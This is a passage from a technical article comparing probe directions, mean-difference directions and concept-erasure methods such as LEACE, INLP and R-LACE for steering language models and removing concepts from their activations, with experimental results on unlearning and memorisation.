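Their toy experiment places the concept along (1, 0) and adds two kinds of noise. One has variance σ² in every direction, and the other lies along a single line at an angle set by τ. They prove that, among weight vectors of the form (1, w₂), the variance of the score is smallest at

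w₂ = −sin τ cos τ/(σ² + cos² τ).

This is the direction of Σ⁻¹δ for their noise. For example, with τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, w₂ is −0.83, so the best classifier points 40° away from the concept. The mean difference stays at (1, 0) for every τ, apart from sampling error. In a second experiment, they stretched the concept's coordinate by a factor of 1,000. This multiplies that coordinate of δ by 1,000 but divides the classifier's weight on it by the same factor.

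The true direction of a concept in a real network is unknown, so the researchers added known features to images. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed single body parts on computer-generated birds. They used the change in a network's activations when the feature is added to an image as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, δ had a higher cosine similarity with this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a linear classifier similar to a probe. The classifier was better than δ at separating images with the feature from images without it. The alignment test is somewhat biased towards δ because the "true direction" is also a difference between activations, but it is the direction in which the concept changes them.

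Removing a shortcut is closer to unlearning. The researchers trained networks on data in which the timestamp or the brightness was correlated with one class, so the networks learned to rely on it. They then fine-tuned each network with an extra loss that penalises changes in the output when activations move along the chosen direction. This loss is the squared product of the output's gradient and the direction. On VGG16, an attribution method assigned 62% of the prediction to the timestamp before correction, 54% after correction with the best of four classifier directions, and 26% with δ. For the X-rays, accuracy on clean images stayed at 78% with δ but fell to 69% with the support vector machine's direction.

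The other two networks gave more mixed results. The table shows percent accuracy on images that all contain the artefact and on clean images. "Best classifier" is the highest score among lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and the support vector machine.

| Network and artefact | Artefact images, uncorrected | Best classifier | δ | Clean images, uncorrected | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
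| ResNet18, brightness | 48 | 74 | 67 | 76 | 75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54 | 60 | 73 | 84 | 76 |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 79 | 79 | 79 | 84 | 83 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 | 50 | 61 | 79 | 74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 | 55 | 61 | 87 | 86 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 82 | 82 | 79 | 87 | 84 |

Logistic regression did better than δ on ResNet18's brightness shortcut. Pahde and colleagues suggest this may be because other useful signals correlate with the artefact's direction. The band-aids, which occur naturally in the skin photographs, had little effect on these two networks before correction, so there was little to correct. On ResNet18's timestamp shortcut, δ raised accuracy by 19 points on images with the artefact but lowered it by 8 points on clean ones. On EfficientNet-B0, the classifier directions left both clean accuracy and the two artificial shortcuts almost unchanged,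 so the high clean accuracy mainly shows that the edit did very little.

### Which direction is best if the model's own readout is unknown?

Later layers have to extract a concept from the activations h before they can use it. Suppose they do this with a linear score βᵀh + α, which I will call the readout.

 

The values of β are usually unknown, and the labels on the prompts may not match the model's concept exactly. EleutherAI's blog post examines which steering direction is safest under those conditions. It assumes only that the readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label.

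The proof first shows that βᵀδ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the readout's average score would be no higher on activations with the concept than on those without it. Replacing each score by its class average cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages by the overall average cannot raise it either, because the class averages are equal or in the wrong order. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption. The post also proves the converse, that any β with βᵀδ > 0 beats a constant guess when β is rescaled and α is chosen suitably.

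Now write β = aδ + r, where r is perpendicular to δ and a is positive. A step of length one along a direction u changes the readout by

uᵀβ = a(uᵀδ) + uᵀr.

Nothing is known about r, so if u has any component perpendicular to δ, steering along u will move some possible readout the wrong way. If u = δ/‖δ‖, the second term vanishes and the change is a‖δ‖, which is positive for every possible readout. The mean difference is therefore the best steering direction in the worst case. This guarantees only the sign of the change, since a can be very small, and it applies to steering, not to projecting the direction out.

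When β is known, it is the best direction to use, just as ŵ is the most efficient direction for changing the probe's own score. In the two-dimensional example, whether ŵ or δ works better depends on β. If β = (1, 2), the same as the probe's weights, moving one unit along ŵ raises the readout by 2.24, and moving one unit along δ raises it by 1. If β = (1, −1), which also separates the class means, moving one unit along δ still raises the readout by 1, but moving one unit along ŵ lowers it by 0.45.

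The argument for the probe is that training, not an adversary, determines a real model's readout. Training rewards accurate predictions, and a layer that reads a concept accurately has to cancel correlated noise, as a probe does. If training made the readout close to optimal for the same data, β would be close to Σ⁻¹δ and ŵ would be the better direction to remove. Whether this happens has to be tested experimentally.

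### Comparisons on language models

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) presents a method for making a model's answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. It names the probe's weight vector and the line between the class means as the two natural choices of direction. Wang and Veitch (2025), who replicated the set-up on Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, report that shifting along the line between the means worked best. The method still uses probes to choose which heads to edit, taking the 16 out of 1,024 whose probes are most accurate.

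Wang and Veitch also found reason to doubt that probe accuracy identifies the best heads to edit. When they used the mean shift, the heads selected by probe accuracy gave clearly better results than random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 heads individually and found five where editing that head alone matched fine-tuning the whole model. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

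In the same year, Marks and Tegmark compared the directions on true and false statements. Classifiers based on the mean difference were about as accurate as logistic regression, and the mean difference had more influence on whether the model treated a statement as true. They used the mean difference, δ, as the concept's direction. For classification, they recommend adjusting it for the covariance, as Σ⁻¹δ, if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a different edit, which reverses each activation's component along the probe direction, measured from the average activation. Of the directions tested, the mean difference again had the most influence on the output.

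Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts and 144 training examples for each. In the detection test, each method scored new texts, including some chosen to resemble the concept without containing it. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. In the steering test, they added each direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model then rated the answers for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

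| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The probe and the mean difference did not differ significantly at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Both PCA methods were poor detectors, as expected when a concept accounts for only a small share of the variation. ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and the model's output, scored higher, so δ is far from the best direction available. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The experiment tested adding a concept, so it is only indirect evidence about which direction to remove.

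Emneby and colleagues ran a test that is closer to removal. They trained probes on 8,000 names to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They then replaced one person's component along the probe direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. This swap moves the activation only by the difference between the two people's components, much as projecting out a direction subtracts only the component that is there.

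With the unpenalised probe, the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A ridge probe with a strong penalty reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the effect of the swap reduced it to 6.4. The order was reversed for predicting birth year. On the data used for fitting, the unpenalised probe left 7% of the variance in birth year unexplained, the ridge probe 25% and the directly trained direction 69%.

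In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the unpenalised probe's directions were almost perpendicular (89.8°) to the directly trained ones, while the ridge probe's were 28.9° away. Sampling error cannot explain this result, because the researchers used every possible input sequence of up to eight symbols. These models' readouts evidently differed from an unpenalised probe. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on edits, and they found that too strong a penalty also made edits worse. Jiang instead chose the penalty by the probe's accuracy, which suits a probe meant for measurement better than one meant for editing.

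Steering with the mean difference, δ, can also fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used δ to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviours such as preferring immediate rewards. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of the answers moved the opposite way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering worked best when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions and the two classes overlapped little along δ. A developer can check both conditions before editing the model.

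Braun also changed the prompts used to compute δ, adding instructions, worked examples or both. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet their average effects were similar. The mean-difference direction for a behaviour therefore depends on the prompts used to compute it.

On the datasets that were hard to steer, the classes overlapped along δ but separated almost completely along the logistic regression and linear discriminant directions. This separation does not establish that the probe finds a concept that δ misses, because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations that the classifiers were fitted to. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels. Only held-out examples could show whether those directions carry real information about the behaviour.

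### What the probe gets right

The covariance that pulls ŵ away from the concept also helps detect the concept. Two activations can have the same component along δ when one contains the concept and the other contains unrelated noise that points the same way. The filter Σ⁻¹δ uses the rest of the activation to tell these cases apart, and no linear score does this better when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present. The tie in the Gemma experiment suggests that this advantage can disappear in practice, perhaps because 144 examples are too few to estimate the covariance of thousands of coordinates.

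To remove a concept from an activation, an edit must measure how much of the concept is present, using the filter, and then subtract that amount along the pattern. Projecting out ŵ uses the filter for both steps, and projecting out δ uses the pattern for both. LEACE measures with the filter and subtracts along the pattern. In the heartbeat example, that means computing h₁ − h₂ to find the brain signal and subtracting it from the first sensor only, which leaves the heartbeat intact in both sensors.

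## Does projecting out the probe direction erase the information?

Projecting out the probe direction ŵ usually doesn't erase the information. It gives every activation the same score on the original probe, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can usually still find the concept. A theorem gives the exact condition on the class means under which no linear probe can find it.

### When no linear classifier can recover a label

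In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) call a label linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it from the activations with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, including the one that logistic regression minimises. They prove that a label is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means that δ, the difference between the two class means, is zero.

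If the classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. As in the proof about steering, replacing each score with its class average cannot raise a convex loss, and when the means are equal, this replacement gives every input the same score.

Equal means are also necessary. When w = 0, the best logistic regression can do is give every input the probability p, the share of examples with the concept. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then −p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the mean of the examples with the concept minus the mean of those without it. If δ is not zero, a small step along δ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

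The theorem is about loss, and a linear classifier can still beat chance on accuracy. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate that is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the coordinate is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. Both classes have mean 0, so logistic regression learns a constant. Yet if the classes are equally common, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of the examples correctly. A refit test that uses only logistic regression would not detect this remaining information.

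An eraser also makes the means equal only in the sample used to fit it. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions and δ has length 4, so that the best classifier is 98% accurate. A developer estimates δ from 1,000 examples of each class and projects it out. A linear probe trained on those 2,000 examples then learns nothing, but because of sampling error in the estimate, the best classifier is still about 88% accurate on new examples. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the problem is milder in practice. A refit test should still use examples that were not used to fit the eraser.

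### From the probe direction to LEACE

After an orthogonal projection along ŵ, the difference between the class means is

δ − (ŵᵀδ)ŵ.

After projecting out ŵ, the remaining difference between the class means has length ‖δ‖ sin θ, where δ is the original difference and θ is the angle between ŵ and δ. It is zero only if ŵ is parallel to δ. An unpenalised probe's direction generally isn't, so projecting it out generally fails to erase the concept. A strong penalty turns ŵ towards δ, so it can improve erasure while making the probe less accurate.

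For example, suppose two equally common classes have means that differ by δ = (2, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8) and an accuracy of 95%. Projecting out its direction leaves only the component along (0.62, 0.78). The class means are still 1.25 apart on that axis, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.33, so a new probe reaches 68%. Projecting out δ instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same mean in both classes, so a new probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

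Projecting out δ also discards everything else that the first coordinate held. Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest edit that guards the label. A linear edit h → Ph + c guards a yes-or-no label exactly when Pδ = 0. This condition requires P to remove δ but doesn't determine where P maps the points, so P doesn't have to be an orthogonal projection. Their solution, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), whitens the activations (rescales them so that all directions have variance 1 and none are correlated), projects out the direction that δ has in the whitened space, and then undoes the whitening.

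With Σ_x for the covariance of all the activations and μ for their average, whitening multiplies h − μ by Σ_x^(−1/2) and turns δ into Σ_x^(−1/2)δ. Projecting that vector out and undoing the whitening subtracts

δ · δᵀΣ_x⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ_x⁻¹δ)

from h. Since Σ_x = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, the vector Σ_x⁻¹δ is a multiple of w = Σ⁻¹δ. The multiple cancels, which leaves

h → h − δ · wᵀ(h − μ) / (wᵀδ).

The general formula uses the covariance between activations and labels in place of δ. A later EleutherAI post proves that this covariance equals p(1 − p)δ for two classes.

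The formula uses the filter, w, to measure how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the pattern, δ. In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with μ₁ + 0.8(h₂ − μ₂), the value predicted from the second coordinate, and leaves the second unchanged. The noise that the two coordinates share remains. The table compares the edits, each set up to keep the average activation unchanged.

| Edit | Accuracy of a new probe | Mean squared change |
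|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| Projecting out ŵ | 68% | 0.83 |
| Projecting out δ | 50% | 2.00 |
| LEACE | 50% | 1.36 |
| Subtracting δ by true label | 50% | 1.00 |

Of the four edits, projecting out ŵ changes the activations least, because they vary little along ŵ. It is also the only edit that fails to erase the concept.

The last row is a variant from the EleutherAI post for cases where the true label of every input is known. With equally common classes, it subtracts δ/2 from activations with the concept and adds δ/2 to the rest. Because the edit depends on the label, it can add new information about the label to the activations. For example, if the original activations were whole numbers and δ were 0.5, edited values would lie a quarter below a whole number for inputs with the concept and a quarter above for the rest. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from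 scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE doesn't use the label of the input it edits, so it can't add information about that label.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector, which can cause problems in practice. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout a model, the activations of some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection along δ just enough to keep the total variance from rising. Any mixture of the two edits still sends δ to zero, because each edit does.

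### Refitting the probe on real activations

Jiang applied the refit test to single-direction removal. Each model learned to track one of three things: whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones so far, the combined effect of a series of permutations of three objects, or how deeply brackets are nested. For each task, Jiang trained five architectures (a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks) four times, for a total of 60 small models. Each had four layers and 128-dimensional activations.

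A new probe trained after the projection came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 on the transformer's first layer in the bracket task and went from 0.987 to 0.988 on Mamba's last layer in the odd-or-even task. A probe for several classes has several weight vectors, and the label stayed readable even when Jiang removed all of them.

The models' behaviour didn't reliably indicate whether the information was gone. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could read the nesting depth as well as before. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by between 0% and 4.9%. If the information is still there, a developer can't conclude from a large drop that the edit erased the concept, or from a small drop that the model didn't use it.

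Jiang explains this with an activation that holds the same label twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, projecting out its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can recover the label perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's behaviour depends on which copy its later layers use. But the example only works if something makes the probe ignore the second copy. With two identical copies, a probe with the usual penalty on squared weights would weight both equally, so its direction would be parallel to δ and the projection would remove both. If the second copy is noisier, the probe relies mainly on the first, and the projection leaves most of the second.

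Unequal noise can also explain why Jiang's probes recovered so completely while the probe in the two-dimensional example fell to 68%. In the Gaussian model, the squared separation between the classes is the sum of δᵢ²/σᵢ² over the principal axes, and the probe's weight on each axis is δᵢ/σᵢ². Suppose ten axes contribute equally to the separation and each has four times the variance of the one before. The probe's direction lies almost entirely along the two or three axes with the least variance. Projecting it out removes a sixth of the squared separation, and a probe that started at 95% can be retrained to 94%. Activations in real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions with very unequal variances, so a single probe direction should usually account for only a small part of the information a probe can use.

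### Iterative nullspace projection

If a new probe works after the edit, one can remove its direction as well, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the current activations.
2. Project its weight vector out of every activation.
3. Return to step 1, and stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest class.

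The directions are at right angles to one another, so the successive projections are equivalent to a single orthogonal projection that removes one dimension per round.

Their main test used GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier distinguished words with male associations from words with female associations with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Learned directions worked better than hand-picked ones. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "he" and "she".

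Jiang used INLP to retest whether the models needed the information and found that they did, although removing a single direction had suggested otherwise. The test measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model lost, with a random subspace of the same size as the control. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the INLP subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 3.9%. After fine-tuning on the odd-or-even task, the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces.

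These figures have wide margins of error; the standard deviation across Pythia's four training runs was 0.35. The pretrained models' activations have 768 dimensions, and Jiang allowed at most 256 rounds. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance within that limit, and new probes on the odd-or-even task still averaged 54% on Pythia and 64% on Mamba, where chance is 50%. On the bracket task, removing a random 256-dimensional subspace made Pythia lose 42% of its relative accuracy, so much of the damage there came from removing a third of the layer's dimensions.

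One small Mamba model was an exception. Removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe on its last layer down to 51.4% accuracy, but the model still solved the odd-or-even task as accurately as before. Only the steps that turn the activation into an answer come after that layer, so the information must have survived in the edited activations in a form that those steps could use and the probe could not.

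### Finding one direction that is enough

INLP often removes more than it has to because each round removes the direction that best predicts the label, rather than the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves that these directions differ for linear regression. The best predictor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the activations and y holds the labels. The direction to remove is the covariance Xᵀy, and after removing it once, linear regression predicts the label no better than a constant. For a yes-or-no label on centred activations, Xᵀy is a multiple of δ.

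Logistic regression has no such formula in their framework, so they search for the answer with an adversarial method called R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure). One player chooses a projection that removes k directions, and the other chooses a linear classifier for the projected activations. The classifier's player tries to lower the loss and the projection's player tries to raise it. The set of such projections isn't convex, which makes the search hard, so R-LACE widens it to all symmetric matrices with a fixed trace and eigenvalues between 0 and 1. It then repeats three operations:

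1. Hold the projection fixed and take a gradient step that improves the classifier.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and take a gradient step that makes the projection more damaging.
3. Move the resulting matrix to the nearest one in the allowed set.

The comparison used biographies, with the language model BERT representing each text. One classifier predicted the subject's gender from the edited activations, and another predicted the subject's profession, which the edit was meant to preserve. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

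| Edit | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, one round | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

One round of INLP is the same as projecting out a single probe direction. It preserved profession accuracy completely but left gender almost perfectly readable.

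The theorem about class means explains why R-LACE needs only one direction. An orthogonal projection that removes a single direction can guard a yes-or-no label only if that direction is the mean difference δ, so the adversarial search can at best find δ. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected δ out of the word vectors from the INLP experiment. This single projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less, though INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations. On the BERT biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that R-LACE came close to erasing gender, while LEACE erased it fully with a small edit and was about a hundred times faster.

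### How many directions does a concept take?

"Null It Out", the original INLP paper, concluded from its long runs that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But removing one direction is always enough to linearly erase a yes-or-no label. INLP removes so many because removing each probe direction takes away only part of the difference between the class means.

Erasing a label with k classes can require removing up to k − 1 directions, because that many differences between class means can be independent. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT with 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left enough information for a new classifier to do better than guessing the most common part of speech. The choice of method also changed where the concept appeared to be located, since erasure hurt BERT's ability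 to fill in missing words most at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. The INLP result is hard to attribute to parts of speech because INLP removed so many dimensions.

A harder problem for unlearning is that the probe's label may not cover all the information that needs to be removed. A probe that separates texts about virology from ordinary texts has a yes-or-no label, and removing a single direction can erase the linear evidence for it. This hides whether a text is about virology, but not which virus it describes or which of four answers to a question is correct, because the probe wasn't trained to make those distinctions. Erasing them would require labels for each one, and the number of directions to remove would grow with the number of labels.

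Guarding can also fail within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across all the biographies but still predict it among nurses, because the class means can be equal overall and differ within a profession. They address this by training each round's classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. By the same reasoning, a developer who guards a topic across a mixture of texts should repeat the refit test on narrower groups, such as exam questions or computer code.

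### What nonlinear classifiers still find

In the two-dimensional example, LEACE hides the concept from every classifier, because two Gaussian classes with the same covariance are identical once their means are equal. Real classes also differ in the spread and shape of their distributions. If two classes both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, no linear classifier helps, but guessing the class from the distance to zero is right about 74% of the time.

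In early experiments, a small neural network could still recover gender from the word vectors after linear erasure, with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and over 90% after R-LACE. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues therefore advise passing linearly erased activations only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer. An edit in the middle of a language model doesn't meet this condition, because the later layers contain nonlinear neurons and normalisations.

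Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested erasure on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took activations halfway through each model, erased one of three concepts (gender, safety or sycophancy) and trained a new neural network with one hidden layer to recover it. After LEACE, the network's accuracy was on average 18.6 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class, compared with about 14 points after INLP. INLP's extra directions evidently remove some nonlinear information that LEACE leaves, but they also make the edit larger.

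Their own method, MANCE, is designed to remove the nonlinear part. It trains a neural-network probe and computes, for each activation, the direction that changes the probe's prediction fastest. It then moves the activation a small step, using only the part of that direction along which similar unedited activations also vary. It repeats this process, retraining the probe every eight rounds. The best version first applies LEACE and then removes the largest difference between the two classes' covariances. When the researchers allowed accuracy on a related control concept to fall by at most 5 points, this version reduced the average excess to 0.0 points and reached chance in 34 of the 38 cases that stayed within the limit. A variant that could move activations in any direction left an average excess of about 10 points. Gender was the hardest concept to remove because it correlates with profession,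 its control concept.

On the gender data, MANCE took about eight minutes, while LEACE took seconds. Unlike with a projection, nobody can build MANCE's edit into a weight matrix, because every activation needs its own search for similar ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes an alternative that is still an orthogonal projection. Its first stage, based on LEACE, equalises the classes' means, and its second trains the projection to make their whole distributions match. The number of removed directions sets the balance between erasing the concept and preserving everything else. Since the result is a single projection matrix, a developer could apply it to weights just as they would a projection along ŵ.

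Neither method guarantees that a different classifier would fail to detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier nonlinear erasers, designed to defeat one family of classifiers, worked poorly against others. They conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in encrypted form, and no feasible test would find it.

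### Later layers can make the signal linear again

Nonlinear information left after the projection matters because the next layer can make it linearly readable again. For the two classes with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3, a pair of neurons that computes the distance from zero outputs 0.8 on average for the first class and 2.4 for the second. The means now differ, so a linear probe works again one layer after an edit that made every linear probe fail. If the edit covered only some token positions, a later layer can also bring the concept back from the others. Either process could explain the partial recovery that Rupa and Andy saw two layers after their projection.

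Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model may fail when applied together, because editing the first layer changes the inputs to later layers and shifts their class means. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers in order, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it to all the data, run the edited activations through to the next layer, and repeat the process at each remaining layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because removing dozens of dimensions at every layer reduces the model's output to gibberish.

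Belrose and colleagues scrubbed parts of speech from seven models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers. With LEACE, LLaMA 7B's average prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model depends heavily on part-of-speech information. An orthogonal method that removes the same mean differences raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. When a concept is erased throughout a network, the choice between an orthogonal projection and LEACE can therefore decide whether the model still works. Parts of speech are a very broad concept, and the study left tests of narrower concepts, including measurements of the model's behaviour, to future work.

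## Does removing the direction, without retraining, make the model forget?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers removed a probe direction from language models' activations without changing the weights. One model still recited text it had memorised. The other models lost hazardous knowledge only when they also lost general knowledge. Similar edits have changed behaviours such as sycophancy and toxicity, sometimes by a lot. A probe can detect information along a direction that the later layers don't use, so removing that direction may not change the model's behaviour.

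### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Suppose again that a later layer extracts a concept with a linear readout βᵀh. Projecting out ŵ changes that readout by

−(ŵᵀh)(ŵᵀβ).

Removing the direction changes the readout by the product of the amount of the direction in the activation and the later layer's sensitivity to it, ŵᵀβ. A probe's accuracy depends only on the first factor. Steering by −cŵ changes the readout by −c(ŵᵀβ), and the researcher can make c as large as they like. If ŵᵀβ is 0.1 and the two classes lie 2 apart along ŵ, projecting out ŵ narrows the gap between their readouts by only 0.2, while steering with c = 30 lowers every readout by 3. Steering along a direction that the model hardly uses can therefore have a large effect even when removing that direction has little.

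In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly measured how much BERT, a model trained to predict words from their context, uses a grammatical property that probes can read from its last layer. They removed the property with INLP and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, unedited | After random removal | After INLP |
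|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

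Probes detected the starts of phrases far better than chance, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. The last row is weak evidence because BERT has only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them ruins the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage (0.09), although six data points are too few to rule out a correlation.

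The effect of removing a direction also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the directions that encode where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. A model may therefore use a property for one kind of prediction but not for another.

### Memorised text survives the projection

Rupa and Andy asked the same question about seven memorised passages, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, that Pythia-70M can reproduce almost word for word. They projected out the probe direction at the fourth layer, where the probe's advantage over the paraphrase control was largest.

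The signal at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161, and its average over all six layers fell from +0.323 to +0.193, but the model kept reciting the memorised passages. Its average log-probability per token on them fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats, depending on the passage. The MIT licence started at −0.624 nats per token, a typical token probability of 54%, and even the largest drop would leave it at 48%.

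Ordinary text lost 0.025 nats per token. The memorised passages lost two to five times as much, which suggests that the direction is slightly connected to recall. Rupa and Andy conclude that the structure a probe detects and the structure that produces the recitation lie along separable directions.

The experiment gives firmer support to a weaker version of that conclusion. Some signal remained at the fourth layer, and later layers rebuilt part of what the projection had removed, so recall could still depend on information that the edit missed. Memorisation also doesn't explain all of the signal, because a randomly initialised Pythia-70M, which has memorised nothing, showed an average signal of +0.188. In that network the signal peaked in the first layer and disappeared by the last, so training seems to account for the signal in the deeper layers.

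Recitation should survive for a simpler reason. The labels mark only whether a passage is memorised, just as a virology probe's labels mark only whether a passage is about virology. Reciting a licence requires a particular word at each step, and those words would remain in the weights even if "this is memorised" were removed perfectly.

Rupa and Andy found one edit that destroyed both recall and the probe's signal. In a small character-level model trained to recall a secret, they set the embeddings of the secret's characters to zero. The probability of the secret fell by more than five orders of magnitude, and the probe's accuracy fell to 50%. But this edit deletes the model's representation of those characters wherever they occur, so it would be a poor way to make a working model forget one secret.

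### Truthfulness moves, but hazardous knowledge doesn't move alone

Dang and colleagues compared their method of training models to unlearn against editing activations at inference time. They fitted a logistic regression probe to true and false answers from half of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then either added the probe direction to the activations of Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B or removed the component along it, at a range of strengths.

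Adding the direction raised TruthfulQA scores, and removing it lowered them. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, either stayed the same or fell together, so no strength removed only the hazardous knowledge. However, training the weights towards similar targets on forget text lowered WMDP scores much more than MMLU scores.

An inference-time edit of this kind applies the same formula to questions about viruses and questions about history, whereas training can treat them differently because the forget and retain sets supply separate targets. The probe also encodes truthfulness rather than biology or cybersecurity, so a direction fitted to hazardous topics might still do better. The test does show that a strong disturbance along a meaningful direction does not always hide dangerous facts before other knowledge.

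In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), projecting a truth-probe direction out of the residual stream at layer 20 flipped the model's behaviour on only 18.1% of statements. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing 16 of its 16,384 features, chosen because they aligned with the probe and strongly affected the output, flipped behaviour on 12.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe direction flipped 6.8%, and removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%. The direction clearly influences behaviour, but the features most similar to it are not the ones with the largest effect.

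### Detecting, steering and projecting out can disagree

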